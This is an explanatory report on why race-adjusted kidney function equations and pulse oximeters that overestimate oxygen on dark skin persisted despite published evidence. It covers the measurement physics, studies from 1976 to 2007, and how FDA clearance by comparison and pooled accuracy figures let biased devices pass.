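# How institutions tolerated known flaws in kidney equations and pulse oximeters, and what this suggests about AI

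## How kidney function and blood oxygen are estimated

Doctors usually estimate a patient's kidney function from a blood test and a formula, and blood oxygen from a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger. These estimates replace slower, more invasive measurements, but both have had errors that differed for Black or dark-skinned patients. Researchers published the problem in each case, and for years practice hardly changed. The kidney formulas that American laboratories adopted after 1999 contained a term for race, which raised the result of every patient recorded as Black. Professional bodies did not recommend dropping it until 2021. Pulse oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin. Reports of this go back at least to 1987, and nearly all commercial oximeters still have the fault in 2026. These histories are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems also stay in use with documented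 defects.

### Kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter per minute. Laboratories report it in milliliters per minute, scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square meters. A healthy young adult usually has a value above 90.

Clinics must measure this flow indirectly, by injecting a substance that leaves the body only through the kidneys' filters and then drawing blood repeatedly to see how fast it disappears. The classic choice was inulin, a plant sugar, but clinics can no longer use it because it can cause anaphylactic shock. Iohexol, a contrast agent, has replaced it. The reference procedure with iohexol takes ten hours and sixteen blood samples, which *GFR measurement in patients with CKD* calls "virtually unfeasible" in everyday practice. Shorter versions require five samples over four hours if the kidneys work reasonably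 well, or seven samples over eight hours if they work poorly. Even so, only certain centers offer measured GFR, according to KDIGO's *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), the main international guideline.

Everyone else gets an estimate from creatinine, which needs no injection because the body makes it. Muscle cells hold about 95% of the body's creatine, an energy store, and *Kidney function estimation equations* describes how a steady fraction of it breaks down by itself into creatinine. This waste product passes into the blood and leaves through the kidneys. If the kidneys slow down, creatinine builds up until the amount leaving again matches the amount produced. At that point, roughly,

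production = GFR × creatinine level in the blood

and so a halving of GFR doubles the level. The weakness is that a blood test supplies only the level, and production has to be guessed. Someone who makes 20% more creatinine than average will have a level 20% higher with identical kidneys, and a formula that assumes average production will put that person's GFR about 17% too low.

Creatinine production varies mainly with muscle mass. KDIGO (2024) cites a study of otherwise healthy military veterans whose creatinine-based estimates changed considerably after an amputation, while their estimates from cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, did not. Diet also matters, and in another study a meal of cooked meat raised creatinine by about 0.23 milligrams per deciliter, enough to lower the estimated GFR by about 20 points for some hours.

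Besides filtering creatinine, the kidney secretes some of it directly into the urine through its tubules. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* estimates this extra amount at 10% to 40% of what is filtered. Certain drugs block this secretion. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* gives the example of the antibiotic trimethoprim, which raises the creatinine level without changing GFR.

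Researchers build the formulas by measuring GFR in a large group of people and finding the equation that best predicts it from creatinine, with age and sex (and formerly race) as rough stand-ins for differences in creatinine production. The equation's output is the estimated GFR, or eGFR. It can be accurate on average for people like those in the study but far off for an individual patient. According to KDIGO, at best 90% of estimates fall within 30% of the measured value. For a measured GFR of 60, that range is 42 to 78.

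### Blood oxygen

Hemoglobin carries oxygen in the blood, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of hemoglobin with oxygen attached. Measuring it exactly requires drawing blood from an artery and running it through a laboratory analyzer, which gives a value called SaO2. A pulse oximeter estimates the same quantity continuously and without a needle, and its estimate is called SpO2.

The usual pulse oximeter clip holds two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red at about 660 nanometers and one infrared at about 940, and a sensor that measures the light passing through the finger. Hemoglobin with oxygen attached absorbs more infrared and lets more red through, and hemoglobin without oxygen does the reverse. Comparing the two colors would give the saturation if skin, bone and the blood in the veins didn't also absorb light.

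The pulse gets around most of this. With each heartbeat a little extra arterial blood enters the finger and the transmitted light dims slightly. Anything that absorbs a constant amount throughout the beat adds nothing to this flicker. For each color the device divides the size of the flicker by the average brightness, and then it divides the red result by the infrared one. The outcome is the "ratio of ratios":

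R = (ΔT_red / T_red) ÷ (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

Here T is the average light transmitted and ΔT is its change over a pulse. A high R means that the arterial blood absorbed a lot of red light, so it carries little oxygen.

Converting R into a percentage takes an experiment, because simple optics does not capture how light scatters in tissue. Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann (2024) point out in *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* that the conversion is empirical and specific to the device. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen while an oximeter records R from a finger and staff draw blood from a catheter in an artery to measure its oxygen saturation. The manufacturer then fits a curve to the pairs of R and saturation values, often a straight line of the form SpO2 = C1 − C2 × R. A common textbook version is 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.4 gives 100% and an R of 1 gives 85%. The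 constants are fitted to that device and to the particular mix of people who volunteered.

### Why melanin does not cancel

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, does not pulse, so in theory it should cancel out of the calculation. If the skin lets through a fraction m of the red light, the flicker and the average brightness are both multiplied by m, and their quotient stays the same. Yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, concluded in *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024) that the method "appears to be insufficient".

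The argument on paper fails because it uses a single m. An LED emits a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometers wide, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) traces the error to this. Red light that has crossed dark skin has, on average, a slightly longer wavelength than the light that left the diode. Absorption by hemoglobin without oxygen falls steeply at longer red wavelengths, so the same blood produces a smaller red flicker, which makes R too low and SpO2 too high. On the textbook line, a fall in R from 0.88 to 0.80 raises the reading from 88% to 90%. Infrared light adds little to the error because the absorption curves are fairly flat in that range.

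Fully oxygenated blood contains almost no deoxygenated hemoglobin, the form with the steep absorption curve, so the error is small in healthy people and grows as saturation falls. This is a serious flaw in a device meant to detect low oxygen.

There is decent experimental evidence that melanin biases pulse oximeters by shifting the wavelength of the LED light that gets through the skin. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025), in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, painted a glass slide with nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs short wavelengths more than long ones. The polish shifted the center of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometers. With the slide in front of an artificial finger filled with human blood, an LED oximeter read higher, especially at low saturation. The readings of a prototype using lasers, which emit practically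 one wavelength, did not change. The researchers then tested nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. One LED oximeter read an average of 3.25 points too high in the dark-skinned group and 1.03 in the light-skinned group. The average errors were 3.07 and 2.27 points for a second model, and 0.26 and −0.01 for the laser prototypes. The sample was small, and four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. But Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, found the same pattern in a physics simulation, where melanin shifted the calibration curve for LEDs but not for lasers.

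The width of the LED band may not explain the whole error. In *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models*, Chan, Rathod and Franklin (2025) simulated light at two exact wavelengths, with no band to shift, and R still fell as melanin rose. They suspect a different assumption behind the ratio, that in everybody red and infrared light travel equal distances through tissue and lose equal amounts to scattering. Blaney and Fantini accept that several effects may add up, and that dark skin also weakens the signal with any light source. Lasers would probably remove much of the error, but perhaps not all of it.

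Which patients get inaccurate pulse oximeter readings depends on the volunteers used to calibrate the device. Calibration groups have usually been about 85% light-skinned, so the curve fits light skin and the device reads high on dark skin. Benner and colleagues point out that calibrating on a mostly dark-skinned group would instead make oximeters read too low on light-skinned patients, setting off needless alarms.

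### Bias, scatter and thresholds

Bias, in the technical sense, is the average difference between an estimate and the reference measurement in a stated group of people. Scatter is how widely individual errors spread around that average, usually measured as a standard deviation. Regulators combine the two into one accuracy figure, Arms. A threshold is a value at which someone changes what they do.

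If an oximeter reads three points too high on a ward that gives oxygen below 90%, a patient whose true saturation is 96% gets a reading of 99%, and their care is rightly unchanged. A patient whose true saturation is 88% gets a reading of 91% and goes without oxygen. The same applies to kidney estimates. A three-point error is irrelevant at an eGFR of 85, but a patient whose true eGFR is 19 and whose estimate is 22 falls on the wrong side of a cut-off of 20.

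Small differences in bias and scatter between groups can produce large differences in missed cases. Doctors call a missed case occult hypoxemia when SaO2 is below 88% but the oximeter shows 92% or more. The threshold is 88% because below it, saturation drops steeply with a small further loss of oxygen pressure. Benner and colleagues used pooled hospital figures from a meta-analysis by Parr and colleagues, in which the bias was 1.16 points for Black patients and 0.44 for White patients, with scatter of 4.48 and 3.80. For a reading of 94%, they subtracted 88 and the bias, divided by the scatter, and looked up the result on the normal curve. For Black patients that is (94 − 88 − 1.16) / 4.48, or about 1.08, which means 14% of those with this reading would have a true saturation below 88%, compared with 7% of White patients.

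Larger scatter in Black patients' readings accounts for about half of their added risk here, so comparing only the average errors, which differ by 0.7 of a point, could make the disparity look minor. If White patients' readings had only the larger bias, their risk of occult hypoxemia would rise from 7% to about 10%. With only the larger scatter, it would rise to about 11%. The model simplifies by assuming errors of the same size at every saturation. Still, across all readings of 92% or higher, it predicts that occult hypoxemia is 2.1 times as likely for Black patients as for White patients, not far from the 1.84 that Parr and colleagues found in hospital data.

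### Decisions that depend on the two numbers

Both measurements matter because hospitals base rules on them. Most of the kidney cut-offs here come from KDIGO, and the last is the one customarily used in the United States. The uses of SpO2 are those the FDA lists, plus eligibility for drug treatment, for which researchers have often used a cut-off of 94%.

| Number | Usual cut-off | What depends on it |
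|---|---|---|
| eGFR | below 60 | The laboratory flags the result as low; if it lasts three months, a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease |
| eGFR | below 30 | Referral to a kidney specialist |
| eGFR | varies by drug | Dose or eligibility; finerenone, for instance, starts at half dose between 25 and 59 |
| eGFR | below 15–20 | Planning for a transplant or dialysis |
| eGFR | 20 or below | Referral for the transplant list in the United States |
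| SpO2 | varies by hospital and illness | Triage and admission; starting, raising or withdrawing oxygen |
| SpO2 | 94% or below | Eligibility for some drug treatments, notably for Covid-19 |

Guidelines warn against relying on a single kidney test result. KDIGO recommends a repeat test before diagnosing chronic kidney disease, and a more accurate measurement when a drug has a narrow safe range. Official documents and actual practice differ more for pulse oximeters. Hospitals use them every day to detect low oxygen, but as of early 2024 the FDA had cleared none of them to diagnose it, only to measure oxygen saturation.

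### Race and skin pigmentation

Much of the evidence on oximeters uses race as a substitute for skin pigmentation, because hospital records include race but almost never pigmentation. Race is a social category that a patient or a clerk enters in a chart, while pigmentation is the amount of melanin in the skin, which an instrument can measure. The FDA calls self-reported race an "inaccurate proxy".

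ConsultantLive's *skin pigmentation may impact capability of pulse oximeters* describes 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco whose self-identified race only loosely matched their skin pigmentation. About a fifth identified as Black, but the researchers classified only 14% as having dark skin, so many of the Black patients must have had medium or light skin. Pigmentation also varies within one person. In many dark-skinned people, the finger is much darker behind the cuticle than under the nail, and a slight shift in the clip's position can change the oximeter's error.

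Melanin causes the oximeter's error, and race is a rough marker of how much melanin a patient has. The race term in the kidney formulas did not stand for any such physical quantity. Skin color plays no part in the chemistry of creatinine, and the term depended only on the race recorded in the patient's chart.

The race term was also deliberate. Black participants in the studies behind the equation had higher creatinine on average at the same measured GFR, and the adjustment for this was written into the equation, where any reader could see and dispute it. Some nephrologists still argue that it made the estimates more accurate. The oximeter error was an unintended result of using cheap, durable LEDs and calibrating on mostly light-skinned volunteers, and manuals don't state how large it is for a given patient. A laboratory can delete a race term by changing its software, but an oximeter that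 reads high on dark skin needs a new calibration or different hardware.

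## Early reports of oximeter error on dark skin, 1976–2007

Decades before the first pulse oximeter, engineers knew that skin pigment disturbs optical oxygen readings. Devices of the early 1940s shone red and infrared light through the ear. They could track changes in a person's oxygen saturation but not measure its true value, because pigment and other tissue absorbed an unknown share of the light. From 1948, Earl Wood, a physiologist at the Mayo Clinic, addressed this problem with a small balloon that pressed the blood out of the ear. His device used the light that passed through the bloodless ear as that person's baseline, then measured the change when the blood returned. Quaresima and colleagues credit Wood's oximeter with compensating for differences in melanin, but its lamp and photocells were unstable, and doctors rarely used it to monitor patients during surgery.

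### Hewlett-Packard's ear oximeter

In late 1974 Hewlett-Packard (HP), which then made medical instruments as well as electronics, brought out an ear oximeter that needed no squeezing and no calibration on the patient. The device, the 47201A, measured light at eight wavelengths between 650 and 1,050 nanometers. Merrick and Hayes (1976), in *Continuous, Non-Invasive Measurements of Arterial Blood Oxygen Levels*, explained the reasoning for HP. Every substance in the ear absorbs each color of light to a different degree. Each wavelength therefore gives one equation, with the amounts of all these substances as unknowns, and with enough equations one can solve for the two forms of hemoglobin and ignore the rest. HP found by experiment that eight were enough. The formula was

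saturation = (A₀ + Σ Aₙ log Tₙ) ÷ (B₀ + Σ Bₙ log Tₙ)

Here Tₙ is the fraction of light that gets through the ear at wavelength n, and the A's and B's are constants that HP fitted to measurements on volunteers. A₁ to A₈ add up to zero, and so do B₁ to B₈. Anything that dims all eight colors by the same factor therefore changes every logarithm by the same amount, and the changes cancel. Melanin absorbs some colors more than others, so its effect doesn't cancel. HP needed measurements on dark-skinned volunteers to fit constants that accounted for it.

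HP recruited volunteers "to represent a broad distribution of racial characteristics" and calibrated the device against their arterial blood at reduced oxygen levels. Merrick and Hayes reported the standard deviation of the errors, in percentage points, separately for Black and other volunteers. The last column here shows the accuracy HP stated in the specifications.

| True saturation | Black volunteers | Other volunteers | Stated accuracy |
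|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 1.90 (168 readings) | 1.31 (298 readings) | ±1.7 |
| 80–90% | 2.22 (46) | 1.72 (82) | ±2.0 |
| 70–80% | 2.74 (30) | 2.08 (86) | ±2.3 |
| 60–70% | 2.11 (4) | 1.26 (10) | ±2.6 |

Overall, the errors scattered about a third more widely for Black volunteers, 2.08 points against 1.55. The accuracy HP stated held for the pooled group, but the scatter for Black volunteers was larger than that at every saturation above 70%. The claim that the device was accurate "regardless of skin pigmentation" was therefore somewhat overstated, though a doctor who read the article could see this and allow for it.

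*Ear oximetry* (1976), an independent test, compared ear oximeter readings with blood samples and reported that HP's readings came closest to the true values and depended relatively little on skin pigmentation.

The HP device cost $8,200 and weighed 37 pounds. Some later accounts make it sound better than it was. Parkins, in *A choppy history of racial bias in oximetry*, counts 248 Black volunteers, but that is the number of their readings, and one person could supply several. Parkins also says doctors calibrated the device with the patient's own blood, whereas Merrick and Hayes stress that the patient played no part in calibration.

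### Two wavelengths and secret calibration

Also in 1974, Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, presented the principle of pulse oximetry at a conference in Osaka. His method used the pulse to distinguish arterial blood from everything else in the tissue, so it needed only two wavelengths of light. A pair of LEDs could replace HP's lamp, spinning wheel of filters and fiber-optic cable. The American company Biox patented a model in 1980, and over the next decade pulse oximeters became standard hospital equipment. According to Hewlett-Packard's *Playing by Ear*, researchers used the HP device for a while to check pulse oximeters. HP eventually adopted the new method, and *A New Family of Sensors for Pulse Oximetry* (Kästle, Noller and colleagues, 1997) describes the finger and ear sensors it was making by then.

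For most purposes, the newer monitors were a great improvement on the HP device. In Fauzia's *Meet the Scientists Who Want to Make Medical Devices Work for Everyone*, Philip Bickler, who directs the Hypoxia Lab at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the HP device "a clumsy clamp". It was found mostly in a few research laboratories. A small, cheap monitor that works imperfectly on dark skin probably helps more dark-skinned patients than an accurate one their hospital doesn't own.

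Still, the change removed a safeguard, because the extra wavelengths had carried information about pigment and the new devices relied on the assumption that pigment cancels out. Accuracy figures for Black volunteers also stopped appearing, but the change in optics was not the reason. A manufacturer could have calibrated a two-wavelength oximeter on a mixed group and printed the same kind of table as HP.

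Meir Kryger, a sleep specialist now at Yale, had used the HP oximeter as a "gold standard" before pulse oximeters succeeded it. In a 2021 *Wired* article by the MIT anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas, he recalls asking the companies' engineers for calibration data when the new devices first came to market. He says they refused to give any technical information, including accuracy on dark skin, and he calls the devices "black boxes hidden with proprietary algorithms".

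This is Kryger's own memory of conversations some forty years earlier, and he has since become scientific adviser to a company that sells an oximeter ring. But Tobin and Jubran, two lung specialists near Chicago, also write in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (2022) that the algorithms in pulse oximeters are trade secrets and closed to scrutiny. A doctor who suspected an error on dark skin would have had to measure it independently, with a catheter or needle in each patient's artery.

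### Mixed results from hospitals, 1985–1998

Several groups measured whether oximeters erred more on dark skin, and their results conflicted. Martin, Johns and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, the oldest from 1976, in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation of arterial oxygen saturation* (2024). Among the 1985 studies, Ries and colleagues tested two ear oximeters on lung patients during exercise and found that the devices overestimated oxygen saturation more on darker skin, while Wang and Poh, in Singapore, found no effect of pigmentation.

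Wang and Poh relied on correlation, which cannot detect this kind of error. If an oximeter reads exactly four points too high on every dark-skinned patient, its readings still rise and fall with the true values, and the correlation within that group is perfect.

Histories of the problem often begin with a 1988 study by Cecil and colleagues (some timelines date it to 1987), which compared readings from two pulse oximeters, the Nellcor N-100 and the Ohmeda 3700, with blood samples from 152 hospital patients. Reviewers disagree about what it showed. Plaisime (2023), in *Undiagnosed and Undertreated*, cites it as evidence that the devices were less accurate on darker skin, and Martin and colleagues also count it as finding an error. Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, list its bias as "clinically insignificant".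 Only 15 of the patients were Black, so the study could not have settled the matter, and it would have given manufacturers in 1988 little reason to change their products.

Jubran and Tobin's 1990 study was a much clearer warning because it tested a decision that intensive-care doctors make every day. Patients on a ventilator need enough oxygen, but too much can harm them, so doctors lower the supply until the oximeter shows a chosen target. Jubran and Tobin did this with 54 ventilated patients, 29 Black and 25 White, and measured the oxygen pressure in their arterial blood. They counted a pressure above 60 millimeters of mercury, or roughly 90% saturation, as safe. When the oximeter target was 92%, oxygen pressure was safe in 91.7% of the White patients but only 50% of the Black patients.

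Both the average error and the scatter were about 2 points in White patients and above 3 points in Black patients. With so few patients the percentages are rough, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also appeared at a reading that would reassure most doctors.

Jubran and Tobin suspected that skin pigmentation caused the error, and thought that manufacturers had drawn their calibration data largely from White people. They had no direct evidence that pigmentation disturbed the optical measurement. Tobin and Jubran still cite an experiment in which black nail polish disturbed the readings, but the polish made oximeters read too low, the opposite of the error in their Black patients. They recommended that manufacturers collect data from Black patients and develop better calibration algorithms, which did not depend on knowing the mechanism. The study appeared in *Chest*,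 a leading journal for lung specialists, so the doctors who used oximeters most could easily have read it. Even so, *Update on the management of acute respiratory failure using non-invasive ventilation* says that until recently nobody had investigated the problem sufficiently.

In a study published in 1991, Zeballos and Weisman tested 33 Black volunteers during exercise and with reduced oxygen. HP's eight-wavelength device read consistently too low, at worst by an average of 7.1 points, with a standard deviation of 9 points. An error in that direction would not hide a lack of oxygen, but it could lead to needless treatment. Martin and colleagues also list this study among those that found readings too high, so the direction of the error evidently depended on the device. They report that one early pulse oximeter, the Biox IIA with an ear probe, read up to 10.4 points too high at a true saturation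 of about 75%. Zeballos and Weisman had no light-skinned volunteers for comparison, so they could not say how much of the error came from pigment. But their result counts against the idea that HP had solved the problem and the industry then forgot the solution.

Other studies from the 1990s were reassuring, mostly because of their design. Escourrou and colleagues (1990) found no effect of skin color in 101 lung patients during exercise, but only about 5% of them had even moderately dark skin. Bothma and colleagues (1996) avoided that weakness by testing three oximeters on 100 dark-skinned intensive-care patients in South Africa, whose skin color they measured with an instrument. All three oximeters performed within the manufacturers' stated limits. But most of these patients had true saturations above 95%, where the error from melanin is smallest, and the study included no light-skinned patients.

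Adler and colleagues (1998) provide the best evidence from this period against a large effect of skin color. They used a color chart to grade the skin of 295 patients in an American emergency department and found no difference in average error or scatter between light, intermediate and dark skin. The oximeter did fail to get a stable signal more often on dark skin, in 32% of patients compared with 11% in each of the other groups. A nurse can see that a signal is unstable, but can't tell from a steady reading that it is three points too high.

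The review by Martin and colleagues includes 18 prospective hospital studies, the latest from 2022, and half of them report no inaccuracy related to skin tone. Someone who searched the literature in 2000 could honestly have concluded that the question was open. The companies seem harder to defend for leaving it open, because they had the calibration data and could have tested more people.

### Laboratory tests in San Francisco, 2005 and 2007

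Fifteen years after Jubran and Tobin's warning, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, still treated it as uncertain whether pigmentation had an effect. They tested 11 dark-skinned and 10 light-skinned volunteers, who breathed a mixture of air, nitrogen and carbon dioxide through a mouthpiece. A computer estimated arterial saturation from every breath so that an operator could adjust the mixture and hold saturation at a chosen level for two or three minutes. The researchers then compared the saturation of arterial blood with the readings of three commercial oximeters, made by Nellcor, Novametrix and Nonin.

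At true saturations of 60–70%, the three devices read an average of 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin. The gap between the groups was 2.35 points for the Nonin, 3.38 for the Novametrix and 4.30 for the Nellcor. In the dark-skinned volunteers, the average error shrank as saturation rose, to 2.01 points at 70–80%, 0.93 at 80–90% and 0.17 above 90%.

These results established the effect better than any hospital study had, but they also made it look less urgent. Few patients on an ordinary ward have a saturation of 65%, and an average error of 0.17 points at saturations above 90% seems trivial. The volunteers were healthy, lay still and held a steady saturation. Their readings did not scatter more on dark skin, whereas those of Jubran and Tobin's ventilated patients did. Since scatter accounts for many missed cases, the laboratory averages probably understated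 the danger in hospitals. Even in the laboratory, the Nellcor's readings differed significantly between dark and light skin at every level of saturation.

EMCrit, a website for emergency and intensive-care doctors, notes that the sample was also mostly men and left out people with intermediate skin tones. The same researchers addressed both limits in a second study, *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (Feiner, Severinghaus and Bickler, 2007). They recruited 19 men and 17 women with a range of skin tones, and tested oximeters from Masimo, Nellcor and Nonin with both a reusable clip and a disposable adhesive sensor. Dark skin again raised readings at low saturation, more so with the adhesive sensors.

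The error depended heavily on the type of sensor. At true saturations of 70–80%, the Masimo read on average 2.61 points too high with the clip and 1.58 too low with the adhesive sensor. Different instruments could disagree by up to 10 points on the same dark-skinned volunteer at low saturation. This partly excuses manufacturers, because no single correction for dark skin would have suited every device, or even every sensor for one device. But some combinations of device and sensor were already much better than others, and hospitals could have considered this when choosing what to buy.

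These results came with mild advice. Feiner and colleagues told doctors to consider a clinically important bias when a patient's saturation was below 80%, especially if the patient had dark skin, and called for further study. This placed the problem in a range where patients are in obvious danger anyway, although Jubran and Tobin had found errors at a reading of 92%.

The three San Francisco researchers were more direct about the cause. *Equity-Driven Sensing System for Measuring Skin Tone–Calibrated Peripheral Blood Oxygen Saturation (OptoBeat)* (Adams, Mandel and colleagues, 2022) quotes them as writing that most of their subjects in twenty years of testing oximeters had been light-skinned, and that the same was probably true of other testing laboratories. They added that manufacturers had probably calibrated most oximeters on light-skinned people too, "with the assumption that skin pigment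 does not matter". A leading test laboratory was thus admitting a fault in its own work. The rules come up again only with the FDA's 2013 guidance, which asked for as few as two dark-skinned subjects.

### The response from manufacturers

Both San Francisco papers appeared in major anesthesia journals, whose readers use oximeters in every operation. But Bickler tells Fauzia that the 2005 study "was largely ignored", because manufacturers found it inconvenient to accept that their way of testing had a flaw. Manufacturers sold mainly in the United States, Europe and Japan, and Bickler says they resisted any added complexity, such as skin color, and lacked interest in it.

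Doctors also lost track of the earlier reports. After Sjoding's 2020 hospital study drew wide attention to the problem, the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation dated the evidence to "at least 2005". That date leaves out Jubran and Tobin's earlier results, which bear more directly on patient care than the laboratory averages do. The omission may be partly because their results appeared in a journal for lung specialists rather than anesthetists.

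In January 2022, 31 years after requesting better calibration, Tobin and Jubran wrote that they were not aware of any manufacturer that had attempted to build adjusted algorithms into its pulse oximeters. Because the algorithms are secret, a company could have made such a change without these two prominent specialists finding out, even though they were looking for one.

At least one company disputes the general pattern. Barker and Wilson (2022), in *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, say that Masimo designed and calibrated its main technology on nearly equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned people. They reanalyzed laboratory tests in which staff had lowered the oxygen saturation of 75 volunteers from 100% to 70%, and found average errors of −0.20 percentage points for Black volunteers and −0.05 for White volunteers. Both are senior Masimo executives, and their volunteers were healthy,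 so the result is weak evidence about scatter in very sick patients. If the result is right, a manufacturer could nearly eliminate the average error by using a balanced calibration group, which is close to what Jubran and Tobin had asked for in 1990.

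## How oximeters with the error kept being cleared, to 2019

A company must get FDA clearance before selling a medical pulse oximeter in the United States, so every new model gave the agency a chance to catch the error on dark skin. The FDA's *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022), a briefing for its outside advisers, reports that the agency cleared 420 submissions under its main code for prescription oximeters between 2000 and 2020. Manufacturers of new designs had to test accuracy on people, and from 2013 the FDA asked them to include a few with dark skin. But it judged the results mainly by one figure pooled over all volunteers, so a device could be badly wrong on dark skin and still pass.

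### Clearance by comparison

Oximeters reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, the usual route for devices of moderate risk. The manufacturer picks a device already legally on sale for the same use, called the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent". *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), the FDA's guidance for such submissions, suggests a table comparing the two devices' intended patients, place on the body, performance, electrical and mechanical safety, and features such as alarms. The manufacturer explains why each difference won't significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

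Suppose the predicate reads three points too high on dark skin. A new oximeter with the same fault is equivalent to it, and can later serve as the predicate for another. The comparison doesn't require anyone to go back and check the first device on dark skin. At a public meeting of the FDA's advisers, a speaker for the Federation of American Scientists asked the agency to reconsider which oximeters may serve as predicates (FDA, 2022).

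The comparison is only part of the explanation. A new oximeter design's readings also had to match the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, and a good test of this would have exposed the fault however the predicate performed. But many submissions didn't need such a test. A company that builds another firm's cleared oximeter into its own monitor can cite the earlier clearance and show that the monitor doesn't corrupt the readings. A company that modifies its own product without changing the optics or signal processing may also rely on old data. Of 84 submissions the FDA sampled at random, 32 had required no clinical data. These were 10 of the 34 submissions from before the 2013 guidance and 22 of the 50 from after it.

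Each of these exemptions is reasonable, since a new casing doesn't change how light crosses a finger. Together, they let companies reuse an old calibration in new products without taking any new readings from dark-skinned people. Fixing a flawed calibration cost more than keeping it, because the FDA generally treats a significant change to the sensor's optics or to the algorithm as grounds for a new submission, and it recommends new human studies for such changes.

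### The test on volunteers

The test against arterial blood, called a desaturation study, follows much the same procedure as calibration, but staff compare the oximeter's finished readings with the blood samples. According to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*, they draw one sample when the volunteer's saturation has held steady for 30 to 60 seconds and a second after another 30 seconds. They repeat this at several levels between 100% and 70%.

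The FDA published a draft of its guidance in July 2007, the year of the second San Francisco study, and the final version in March 2013. The guidance replaced a general document from 1992. It recommended testing at least ten healthy subjects of varying age and sex and taking at least 200 paired readings of SpO2 and SaO2. At least two subjects, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". The FDA later explained that it had based this share on census figures for race, which are a poor guide to how skin tones are distributed.

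These were recommendations. In the guidance, "should" means "suggested or recommended, but not required", and companies could propose another approach. The international standard for oximeters was looser still and specified neither the number of subjects nor their demographics.

Michael Sjoding of the University of Michigan, who led the 2020 hospital study, said in ACP Hospitalist's *The problem with pulse ox* (2022) that the American standards were not rigorous enough "to ensure that these devices are performing the same in all people". The standards required only small numbers of test subjects, and the FDA did not define "darkly pigmented" or recommend a way to measure it, so companies judged skin color by eye. *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* compared a common visual scale with an instrument in 34 volunteers, and found that the scale often classed people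 as darkly pigmented when the instrument did not. A manufacturer could probably have satisfied the guidance by including two people with medium-brown skin.

The laboratory conditions also favored the devices. Staff may warm the volunteers' hands to improve blood flow, which strengthens the pulse signal. But the FDA cites a clinical study from San Francisco in which the racial differences in accuracy appeared when the signal was weak. Manufacturers who claimed that their oximeters worked with poor blood flow could support the claim with tests on a bench instrument that imitates a faint pulse and has no skin. They could therefore submit an oximeter without testing it on people who had both dark skin and poor circulation, as many intensive-care patients do.

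For newborns, the FDA recommended extra arterial samples from patients if the sensor was new, but it made no such recommendation for sick adults.

### How a pooled figure hides the error

The FDA's main measure of accuracy is Arms, the average root mean square error. For each pair of readings, take the difference d between SpO2 and SaO2. Then square the differences, average them over all n pairs and take the square root:

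Arms = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) ÷ n]

Squaring counts errors in either direction and gives large errors more weight. Arms combines bias and scatter, because its square equals the bias squared plus the standard deviation squared. The FDA's limit for Arms is 3 percentage points for sensors that clip or wrap around a finger, and 3.5 for ear clips and for sensors that read reflected light. In a 2023 discussion paper, the FDA put the Arms of recently cleared devices at 2 to 3 points. With an Arms of 3, roughly two-thirds of readings lie within 3 points of the true value and 95% within 6.

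The international standard allows 4 points of error. Sandy Weininger, an FDA engineer who chairs the committee responsible for it, told the FDA meeting that the limits were based on the worst-performing oximeters at the time, and that the standard does not address how much accuracy any particular clinical use requires.

An example with invented figures shows what pooling can hide. Ten volunteers, eight with light skin and two with dark skin, each supply 20 pairs of readings.

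| Volunteers | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 with light skin | 0 | 2 | 0² + 2² = 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 with dark skin | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5² + 2.5² = 18.5 | 4.3 |
| All 10 | 0.7 | | (8 × 4 + 2 × 18.5) ÷ 10 = 6.9 | 2.6 |

The device passes with an overall Arms of 2.6, although its Arms for the two dark-skinned volunteers is 4.3, worse than even the international limit. The difference would matter in a hospital. If errors follow the normal curve, a patient whose true saturation is 88% would get a reading of 92% or more about 42% of the time with dark skin and 2% of the time with light skin.

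The result depends heavily on how many of the volunteers have dark skin. With four dark-skinned people among the ten, the same oximeter would have an Arms of 3.1 and fail. With only two, it could pass with an average error on dark skin of almost 4.8 points. A hospital doctor from the University of Wisconsin raised the same objection with the FDA's advisers in 2022, saying a device accurate for 85% of subjects could win approval while being very inaccurate for the rest.

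*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a British study of devices that Covid-19 patients used at home, confirms with real data that Arms (root-mean-square error) is insensitive to differences by skin tone that could matter clinically.

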